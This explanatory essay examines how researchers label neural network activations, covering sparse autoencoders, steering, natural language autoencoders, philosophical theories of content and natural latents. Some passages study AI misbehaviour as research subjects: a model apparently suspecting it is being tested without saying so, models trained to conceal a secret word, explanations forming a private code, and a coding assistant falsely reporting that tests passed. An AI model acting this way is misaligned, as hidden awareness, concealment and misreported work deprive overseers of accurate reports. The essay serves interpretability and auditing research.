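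These results give researchers some reason to trust labels on stable features, but less reason to trust labels on unstable ones. The region may be a property of the network, but a researcher labels a single direction within it, and the random seed determined that direction.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Features from untrained networks can also receive good descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models of several sizes with random numbers. They also used the weights the models had before training. They trained SAEs on the activations of each version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE and score the descriptions. As a control, they fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word produced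 a different input each time it appeared.

For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained network's, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower. Other common measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, were also similar for trained and random networks in many settings.

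A likely explanation is that a random network still produces related activations each time it receives the same word, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a description such as "the word 'however'" will score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, which fits the expectation that later features are more abstract, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few words.

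Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't establish that an SAE has captured what a trained network learned, though they don't claim that SAEs miss it. The labels on the random networks' features may be correct, since the features do respond to those words, but the labels describe only what was already in the input. To attribute a feature to learning, researchers need to compare the trained network with a random one or test what the feature does.

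### Features of the activations and features of the model

A more general objection is that even stable features in trained networks may not be the variables the model uses in its computation, which are what researchers usually want to find. A standard SAE is fitted to the activations at one layer, without information about what later layers do with them. The features it finds are therefore patterns that summarise those activations compactly.

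Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could describe each object with two active features, one for colour and one for shape, or with a single feature such as "blue square". If every score is 1, the penalty is 2α for the first description and α for the second, so training favours the compound features. "Blue square" would accurately label what activates the feature, but no later layer would use that combination as a unit. Changing α wouldn't help, because one active feature is always sparser than two.

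Activations also contain patterns that a network produces but doesn't use. Suppose ten neurons compute x² from a number x, and the next layer reads only the combination that equals x². The other nine directions are by-products, but they also vary with x, so a researcher who looks only at the ten activations may well give them sensible labels.

Perhaps no single dictionary fits a whole network. A network could store facts about a thousand animals along a thousand directions in a fifty-dimensional space, and represent attributes such as size and furriness in the same space. Some circuits would use the "elephant" direction. Others would use the "size" direction, which might be the same one the network uses for houses. A dictionary of animals would make the size circuits seem to depend on a thousand things at once, while a dictionary of attributes would make the elephant circuits seem to depend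 on fifty.

People who defend SAEs can accept much of this. Paulo and Belrose do not claim that SAEs find a unique decomposition, and the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied clearly mattered to the model's predictions, so they can't all have been by-products. Newer tools also cover more of the computation. Transcoders, for example, learn to imitate what a layer does to its input instead of reproducing a single set of activations. Some researchers try to decompose the weights directly.

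Such tools may come closer to the model's own variables, but researchers will still have to label them. The objection is therefore mainly about which units to label, and it does not settle how to find the right label for a unit.

### Steering and patching

Researchers can directly test whether a model uses a feature by changing it. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text, and then read the output. The direction may come from an SAE, or from the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts. In patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. For example, they might copy an activation from "The Colosseum is in the city of" into the run where the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the model then outputs "Rome", the activation carried information that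 affects the answer.

Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from a causal role, the particular job that a component does. The copied activation might carry the name of the building, the city or the country, and any of these could lead to "Rome". To tell them apart, a researcher has to predict what inserting the activation will and won't change. For example, inserting an activation that carries the building's name should change the model's answer to a question about when the building was finished, but inserting one that carries only the city should not. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a network implements a proposed algorithm, makes such predictions exact.

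The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret. When researchers switch off some of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, later components partly make up for the loss. Switching off a component can also exaggerate its role. If scientists suddenly silence a particular brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers, so the sudden silencing evidently disrupts other regions too. In both cases, the result depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as on what the component does.

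### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that labels activations in ordinary prose. The method uses two models, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone.

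A copied model writes nonsense when it first meets an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin by training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 has written of the source texts. After that, each training step goes as follows:

1. The researchers take a batch of activations that the original model computed while reading ordinary text.
2. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation.
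3. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that led to small errors, and ordinary supervised training makes the reconstructor more accurate.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

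A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Scores typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. The team also ran five tests where they had good reason to expect the activation to contain certain information. Explanations recovered more of this information as training went on, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

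One of their case studies examined a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the explanations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Mentions of Russian appeared before the word "vodka", the obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations named the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

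This is better evidence than another interpretability tool could have given, because it came from the training data rather than another reading of the activations. It directly confirms the guess about the cause, but is weaker support for the exact wording of the explanations. The researchers might have searched for the same faulty examples even if the activations had encoded "reply in Russian" rather than "this user is Russian".

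Researchers can also use the reconstructor to steer the model by editing an explanation. In one experiment, they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between its two outputs to the model's activation. The next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

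The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This result is harder to explain as a word becoming more likely, since neither "reward" nor "penalty" names the answer. However, the behaviour they were steering was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

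### What reconstruction can confirm

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable or to relate to what the activation means. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "French" wherever it now writes "Russian", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the two words back. The reconstructions and their score would stay the same, but every explanation that mentioned either language would be wrong.

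Both models start with English as people use it, which hinders such a swap, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from that usage. In early experiments without the first stage of training, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score measures whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that even a false description can contain enough. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a related system, which the researcher Chalnev developed independently, identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified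 the same activations more accurately.

Anthropic's verbalisers also invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the source text were common and did not become much rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that did not. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to help much in checking individual claims.

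In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a preprint from the company StackOne, Dingeto (2026) tested a publicly released natural language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one specific claim at a time in its explanations. The autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a measurable difference when changed. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the contrast between the high score and the small share of claims that mattered suggests that the score depends mainly on the general gist of an explanation.

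In a small artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, Dingeto also found that the reconstructor relied on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true claims but mostly not the false ones, so the explanation writer and the original reconstructor had developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own system by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, which is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. These tests would not reveal a consistent falsehood, such as swapping "Russian" and "French", because it would survive a paraphrase.

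The best reply is that the explanations still contain useful information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a person who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, the model did better when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that others had trained to conceal a secret word. They converted the difference between each model's activations and the original model's into text, and recovered the word for most of the models.

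Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original method, found that explanations can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about a book's period and about how the model was solving mathematics problems. The researchers then added a short final stage in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but when they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged.

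### Who reads the evidence

Claims about what a model believes are harder to check than claims about a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus 4.6 could suspect it was being tested without saying so. They had a language model grade explanations from 50 points in each transcript, and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. On seven sets of evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion even though the model never voiced a suspicion. The measure also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested.

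The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations had probably picked up the topic of testing rather than a belief that a test was under way. Labels such as "deception" have the same ambiguity. The grader had agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186 explanations, but all three could agree on what an explanation said even if it misdescribed the activation.

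The other methods also need a reader. People label the texts used to train a probe, either directly or by writing rules. Heap and colleagues used the same language model to describe SAE features and to grade the descriptions. After steering, someone has to read the new text and decide whether it has become more dishonest or merely more like fiction. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation directly into English, but summaries from Claude Opus 4.5 shaped that English. Claude was prompted to work out what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it read each passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persists through the later training.

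In each case, a person or a language model connects the activation to the world by reading examples or text and supplying a familiar word. To check whether that word fits, researchers need independent access to the facts, which Anthropic's team had once it found the faulty training examples.

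## What philosophers say fixes the content of a representation

Philosophers have long asked what gives a brain state its content, and much of their work carries over to activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the plus sign to distinguish what a symbol means from why it means that. The sign means addition because of how people use it. A theory of content tries to explain why a representation means what it does. For the "deception" direction, it would specify what makes the label right or wrong, regardless of who wrote it.

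Chalmers writes that most such theories rely on information, on use or on both. Information concerns the conditions that bring a state about, while use concerns the processing and behaviour that the state brings about.

### Correlation and the disjunction problem

On the simplest account, a state represents whatever normally causes it or correlates with it. To find what the deception direction represents, an experimenter would record its scores on many kinds of input and look for the property that best predicts those scores. People who label features from a sparse autoencoder already do roughly this.

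Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe two objections by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to the view that correlation fixes a representation's content. First, brain activity that occurs whenever a person sees a dog also correlates with the image of the dog on the retina, so correlation can't single out the dog as the content. The second objection, which Fodor called the disjunction problem, is that if a horse in poor light sets off the same activity, then on this view the activity means "dog or horse in poor light" and was correct. Responding to an electrical outlet as if it were a face would count as correct for the same reason.

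The same thing happens when researchers choose a label by how well it fits. For example, 1,000 passages might include 100 that contain a lie by the model and another 100 that contain a fictional villain. If the direction scores high on 90 of the lies, 60 of the villains and nothing else, the label "the model is lying" makes 70 errors, 10 for the missed lies and 60 for the villains. "The model is lying or there is a villain" makes only 50, 10 for the missed lies and 40 for the missed villains. A longer label that described exactly the 150 high-scoring passages would make none. Someone who cares only about correlation should prefer this last label, and under it the direction is never wrong.

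*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes a related distinction between information, which is always true, and representation, which may not be. A rock carries information about temperature, just as a thermometer does. One could reply that the thermometer has a function the rock lacks, but this leaves open whether it represents temperature in itself or only for the people who read it. The same question applies to a deception direction, whose score could represent deception for an auditor who has calibrated it, even if detecting deception has no function inside the network.

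### Functions from selection and learning

Teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren associate with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, hold that a state's history determines its function, and its function determines its content. On this view, the dog activity represents dogs because states of that kind helped creatures deal successfully with dogs. Responding to horses played no part in that success, so the response to the horse is an error.

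In a language model, training could play the role of evolution. If a direction developed because it helped the model predict the dialogue of characters who lie, then a high score on a lying villain's dialogue in a novel is a correct detection. The same score is a false alarm if the direction developed because developers penalised the model for falsely claiming to have finished work, and the direction helped it avoid doing so. Directions with these two histories might give identical scores on every input today.

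To tell these histories apart, an experimenter would need saved copies of the model from different stages of training. The experimenter would use them to find out when the direction appeared, which training examples strengthened it, and whether the model would have done worse on those examples without it. The last check matters because training also produces by-products that don't help the model succeed. Most of the methods described so far examine only the finished network. The account also implies that the features in the random networks Heap and colleagues studied represented nothing, because no process had selected them for responding to particular words, even though they did so reliably.

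Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is an influential objection to theories that fix content by history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical copy of a person. Swampman behaves like the original, but he has no evolutionary or personal history, so on these theories his states would have no content. The equivalent for a network is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained model's weights exactly. The resulting model would make the same false reports to its users as the trained one, and an auditor would have just as much need to catch them. So training history is useful to the auditor mainly as evidence about what a direction will do in new situations.

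Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But he argues that they can acquire it once Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Functions can also come from design. Shea's account can therefore apply to language models, which learned from feedback but did not evolve. The file of lucky numbers would still have to learn from feedback before it could have content.

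Landau and Keren stress that a state's function also depends on the components that use it. If later layers use the deception direction only to choose words that suit a crime story, it functions as a genre marker. If they use it to keep a false report consistent when the user asks a follow-up question, that supports the interpretation that the model tracks its own false assertions. Experimenters should therefore trace which components use the direction and what they use it for.

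Chalmers thinks the information a representation carries explains its content well in perception, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. How the system uses the representation explains those better, though it often leaves several interpretations open. Deception is more like these abstract concepts than like an edge in an image, because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. This suggests that a list of the inputs that activate a direction will seldom be enough to show that the direction means deception.

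Williams and colleagues also describe theories based on structure, in which internal states represent a domain because the relations among those states mirror relations in the domain. An experimenter would compare many directions at once and check, for instance, whether those for lying, joking and making a mistake are related to one another as the three acts are. But a single structure can fit several domains. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle could stand for the days of the week or for seven seats at a round table.

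### Harding's criteria as a test procedure

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned ideas like these into three criteria for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate them. A state represents a property, in the context of a task, if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if the state could misrepresent the property. An experimenter might apply them to the deception direction like this:

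1. **Choose the task and the rival readings.** The task could be answering a user's questions about a program the model has written. The hypothesis is that the direction represents the model asserting what it treats as false, and one rival is that it represents obedience to an instruction. The test inputs must include cases where only one of these holds.
2. **Test for information.** Check that the score predicts the model's known falsehoods on these inputs, including those where it disobeys.
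3. **Test for use.** Change what the activation indicates about falsehood, leave what it indicates about obedience alone, and check that the model's answers change as the hypothesis predicts.
4. **Test for misrepresentation.** Raise the score while the model gives an honest report. If the direction represents known falsehood, the model should go on as if it had lied, perhaps by retracting the report or inventing details to support it. Then look for inputs where the score is wrong without any interference, and see whether the same behaviour follows.

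The test for use is easy to get wrong. One popular method, iterative null space projection, trains a probe for a property, erases the direction it finds, and repeats this until no probe succeeds. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that the method doesn't distinguish the hypothesised content from a confounding one. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the model is lying and −1 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if it is obeying and −1 if it isn't. In the training data the two always agree, so every activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a probe for lying could find the direction (0.71, 0.71). Erasing that direction turns both activations into (0, 0), so the model's performance would suffer whichever entry it had been using.

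Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list. Harding includes it, arguing that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone, so the possibility of error needn't be a criterion for diagnosing a representation. It also argues that a general account shouldn't make representation relative to a task. Chalmers treats the possibility of misrepresentation more as a requirement on a good theory of content than as something that determines content. The fourth step is still worth running because it tests a specific prediction about what the model does when the direction is wrong.

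### Causal abstraction

The test for use requires a precise prediction of what an intervention will change. Causal abstraction provides one by matching the network to a simpler causal model, often called the high-level model or algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues use a task in which someone sees two shapes and then two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes whether the shapes match (B₁), then whether the facial expressions match (B₂), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. For two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning face, B₁ is "same", B₂ is "different" and the answer is "no".

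To test whether a network works this way, a researcher proposes that certain activations correspond to B₁. Copying the value of B₁ from a second input, in which the shapes differ, into the algorithm's first run makes B₁ and B₂ agree, so the answer changes to "yes". The researcher then copies the corresponding activations from the network's run on the second input into its run on the first and checks whether its answer also becomes "yes". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. In a network trained on this task, earlier work had found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. Researchers found a match once they rotated the activation space and swapped values along directions in it instead of the values of neurons.

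Geiger and colleagues suggest that a network's activations inherit their content from the variable they match. B₂ stands for "these two faces have the same expression" because of its place in the algorithm, so the activations that match it stand for that too. For deception, the algorithm might contain variables for what the model treats as true, what it asserts, and whether the two conflict. A direction that matched the last variable under swaps would inherit the content "I am asserting something I treat as false".

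This argument assumes that the algorithm's inputs and outputs already have content, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. They set aside how the states that register shapes and faces come to be about shapes and faces. In the deception example, someone would first have to establish which activations record what the model treats as true. Causal abstraction can extend content from a system's inputs and outputs to its intermediate states, but something else has to connect the inputs and outputs to the world.

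The disjunction problem also returns. Suppose a network behaves like the algorithm except on one pair of faces, which it treats as matching when they differ. Interpreted by that algorithm, the network misrepresents those faces, but a slightly odder algorithm with the exception built in matches the network perfectly and makes its state correct. To call the state an error, a researcher needs a reason to prefer the algorithm that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons: the simpler algorithm may predict more, or a larger system may treat the network's answer as a mistake to correct.

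### When every algorithm matches

Rotating the activation space is a linear operation, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires researchers to stop there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if they may use any reversible function to map activations to variables. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

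- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

Because no two inputs produce the same activation, an unrestricted map can work much like a lookup table. It can assign each activation the value the algorithm would have computed, and it can be chosen so that the results of swaps also match the algorithm's. A perfect match of this kind is not evidence of how the network reaches its answers.

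Their experiments went further than the theorem by finding matches in networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads about two friends and must name the one who receives something from the other. With flexible maps, randomly initialised Pythia models matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of swaps. The two smallest models failed to learn the task even after full training. The maps could still align them with the algorithm, but less accurately than before training. On the task with two pairs, a small random network reached over 80%. For another algorithm on that task, however, accuracy stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were not powerful enough.

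Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match on the largest Pythia model in the experiment only after the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as it learned the task. This is a good reason to take linear matches more seriously. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and could miss anything stored in another form. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some networks store concepts non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues, however, know of no case where an intervention has shown this for a variable in a pretrained large language model.

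Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by keeping a broad definition of implementing an algorithm but denying that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. For example, a child who really compares two relations, and can tell up from down, should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear matches helped predict how language models would behave on variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

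For the deception direction, a researcher could find the match on factual questions and then test it on a coding assistant's false reports. Testing it on held-out factual questions wouldn't be enough, since the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues also succeeded on held-out examples similar to their training examples.

### Propositions and attitudes

A correct label for a concept can still leave out most of what an auditor wants to know. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He therefore calls for propositional interpretability, which would identify propositions and the system's attitude towards each, such as belief, desire or supposition.

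"Deception" has the same gap. The concept could be active because the model is deceiving the user or because the user is deceiving the model. Even if we know who is deceiving whom, the model might believe that it is misleading the user, aim to do so, or merely suppose it for a story. Chalmers suggests that a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may mark a disposition of the model rather than a concept it uses, since a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

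Some experiments already decode propositions. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, from which researchers decoded statements such as "there is a black tile on e4". When they altered the activation to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Another group used separate probes for names and countries, then a "binding" probe to match each name with its country, which gave results like "Greg lives in Italy". An analogous test for deception would have to recover who deceives whom and about what.

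Attitudes are harder. Chalmers's rough principle is that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a coding assistant falsely reports that its tests passed. If it aims to mislead the user, learning that the user has already read the test log should change its behaviour, because the lie can no longer work. If it is only producing a typical-looking report, learning this should affect its behaviour less.

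Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the record might list the goal of winning, a judgment with a probability of 0.8 that a certain move will win, and the goal of making that move. Nobody can produce such a record yet. Probes cover states like belief, but there is no obvious way to extend them to goals, and sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than propositions. Chalmers answers critics who deny that AI systems have beliefs by saying that the project needs only a weaker notion, in which a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70 without having a mind.

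### Words or the world

A language model trained on text has been exposed to lies only through language, so its deception direction may represent only patterns in text, however well it passes these tests.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, trace this worry to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistics of their messages well enough to impersonate either one to the other. But it has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the humans. Neural networks use vectors instead of symbols, but that doesn't obviously solve the problem.

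Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that only one of them, referential grounding, connects a representation to things in the world. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain what connects the image to dogs. They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

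They also argue that some language models achieve reference because they stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. Their main candidates are models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which are shaped by people's judgments of their answers. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they allow that some models can achieve reference in limited domains without such feedback. In Shea's terms, feedback that depends on whether an answer is true could give internal states the function of tracking facts. But the states might instead acquire the function of tracking what raters believe, like the human simulator in the vault example. To tell which function they had acquired, an experimenter would need to know how often the feedback came from something other than a person's opinion, such as running the code.

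*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that the history of a language model's words may be enough for them to refer. The argument draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, which Chalmers also discusses, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. People there who say "water" refer to that liquid, even if they are internally just like people on Earth. The words in a language model's training data also have histories, which lead back to people who dealt with water, coconuts and lies. If those histories are enough, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts, since it got the word from the castaways.

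However, their argument is about words, and a model's words can differ in content from its activations. A model's word "lie" could refer to lies even if the direction researchers labelled "deception" tracks obedience to instructions. The word's history gives no reason to think that direction has the same content.

If externalism is also right about activations, researchers can't determine the full content of activations from the network alone. They would also have to investigate where the network's training text and feedback came from. Chalmers suggests they could often avoid this by using descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

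### Identical predictions

Knowing everything a system says and does might still not settle what it means. W. V. Quine argued for this in 1960 by imagining a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present exactly when the other is. The linguist could ask "is this the same gavagai as that one?", but would first have to translate "same", and could do so in a way that makes the answers fit either translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that nothing makes one translation the only correct one.

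Quine allowed his linguist only behaviour as evidence. In the 1970s David Lewis posed a version of the problem in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a person and has to work out that person's beliefs, desires and meanings. Interpretability researchers are in nearly the same position as Lewis's interpreter, because they can inspect and change every number in a network.

The task with shapes and faces shows how much this helps. Besides the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, Geiger and colleagues describe one in which D₁ records whether the shapes match and D₂ records the final answer, which the output copies. The two algorithms give the same answer to every input, but only the one with B₁ and B₂ has a variable for whether the faces match. Intervening distinguishes them, because changing B₁ reverses the answer while changing D₁ has no effect.

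But a researcher may also define a new variable that is "same" whenever D₁ and D₂ agree (counting "yes" as "same"). This variable always equals B₂. With suitably complicated interventions, the researcher can then control the second algorithm exactly as if it were the first. So interventions rule out interpretations only if researchers also limit which variables count, and Sutter and colleagues show how much depends on that limit.

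Some of the remaining indeterminacy is harmless. "The model is deceiving the user" and "the user is being deceived by the model" are true in exactly the same situations, so an auditor doesn't need to know which of them a direction represents. Lying and following an instruction to say something false also occurred together in the data researchers used to train several lie detectors, but each can occur without the other in other situations, so an experimenter can write inputs that distinguish them.

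## Natural latents and the guarantee of translation between minds

Wentworth and Lorell use the statistics of the environment to limit which variables count. They define a class of variables called natural latents, and prove that a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of whatever latents another agent uses, provided that both agents make the same predictions and the second agent's latents meet one further condition.

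### Information at a distance

The theory grew out of Wentworth's account of abstraction. According to *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, to abstract is to keep the information about something that is relevant far away and discard the rest. An astronomer who predicts the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at such distances only a star's total mass and centre of mass matter. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the voltages in the processor, because anything more than a few microns away depends on them only through the numbers they encode. In symbols, f(X) is a sufficient summary of X if

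P[far-away things | X] = P[far-away things | f(X)]

Such summaries can fail. One reader mentioned "row hammer", an attack that repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip to disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. Details that a programmer normally ignores then start to matter.

In 2021 Wentworth turned this account into the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that many kinds of minds learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and hoped to prove theorems about the third. He also hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm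 that would find the abstractions in any environment, and to apply it to the real world to check whether it returned concepts that people recognise.

Information that matters in many distant places can usually also be found in many places. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of a gear. Any chunk of its metal shows how far the whole gear has turned. Once that rotation is known, the jiggling of atoms in one chunk gives no information about the jiggling in a distant one. Natural latents make both properties precise.

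### Two agents with the same predictions

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins with Quine's problem that two models can make identical predictions yet have different internal structures. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the first and second hundred rolls of a die. They agree on the probability of every combination of values, P[X₁, X₂], though they may disagree about other parts of the world. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent Bob uses.

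Their answer uses two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

The bias of a die mediates between batches of rolls, because someone who knew the bias exactly would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. A latent satisfies redundancy if each observable alone determines it, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

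Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant over small patches of its frame, since any patch reveals the colour. A natural latent is redundant in this way and also satisfies mediation, which means that the parts are independent of each other given the latent.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion to the mathematics, illustrates natural latents with two drawings. One artist draws random green and purple lines and sends a copy of only the green ones to a second artist, who adds her own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two drawings. If a summary left out one of them, it would not mediate, because the drawings would still share that line. Including one of the first artist's purple lines would stop the summary from being redundant, because nobody could find that line in the second drawing.

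Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the mediation error by a KL divergence, which expresses in bits how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL( P[Λ, X₁, X₂] ‖ P[Λ] P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ] ) ≤ ε

This equals the average amount of information that X₁ still provides about X₂ for someone who already knows Λ. For redundancy they require

H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for each j

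where the entropy H(Λ | Xⱼ) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xⱼ. It is 0 bits if Xⱼ settles the matter and 1 bit if Λ is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

### A mediator determines everything redundant

The central result, Theorem 1, states that if a latent Λ mediates between observables X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Intuitively, Λ carries all the information X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Λ′ because both of them contain it.

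The exact case has a short proof. Fix any value λ of the mediator, and let p be the probability, given λ, that Λ′ has some value v. Redundancy means that Λ′ has the value v exactly when f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal v. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, and the probability that both equal v is p × p. Therefore

p = p²

and p must be 0 or 1. Each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′, which is what it means for Λ′ to be a function of Λ. If p were 0.5 for each of two values, independent readings from X₁ and X₂ would disagree half the time, but redundancy says that they never disagree.

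In the approximate case, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

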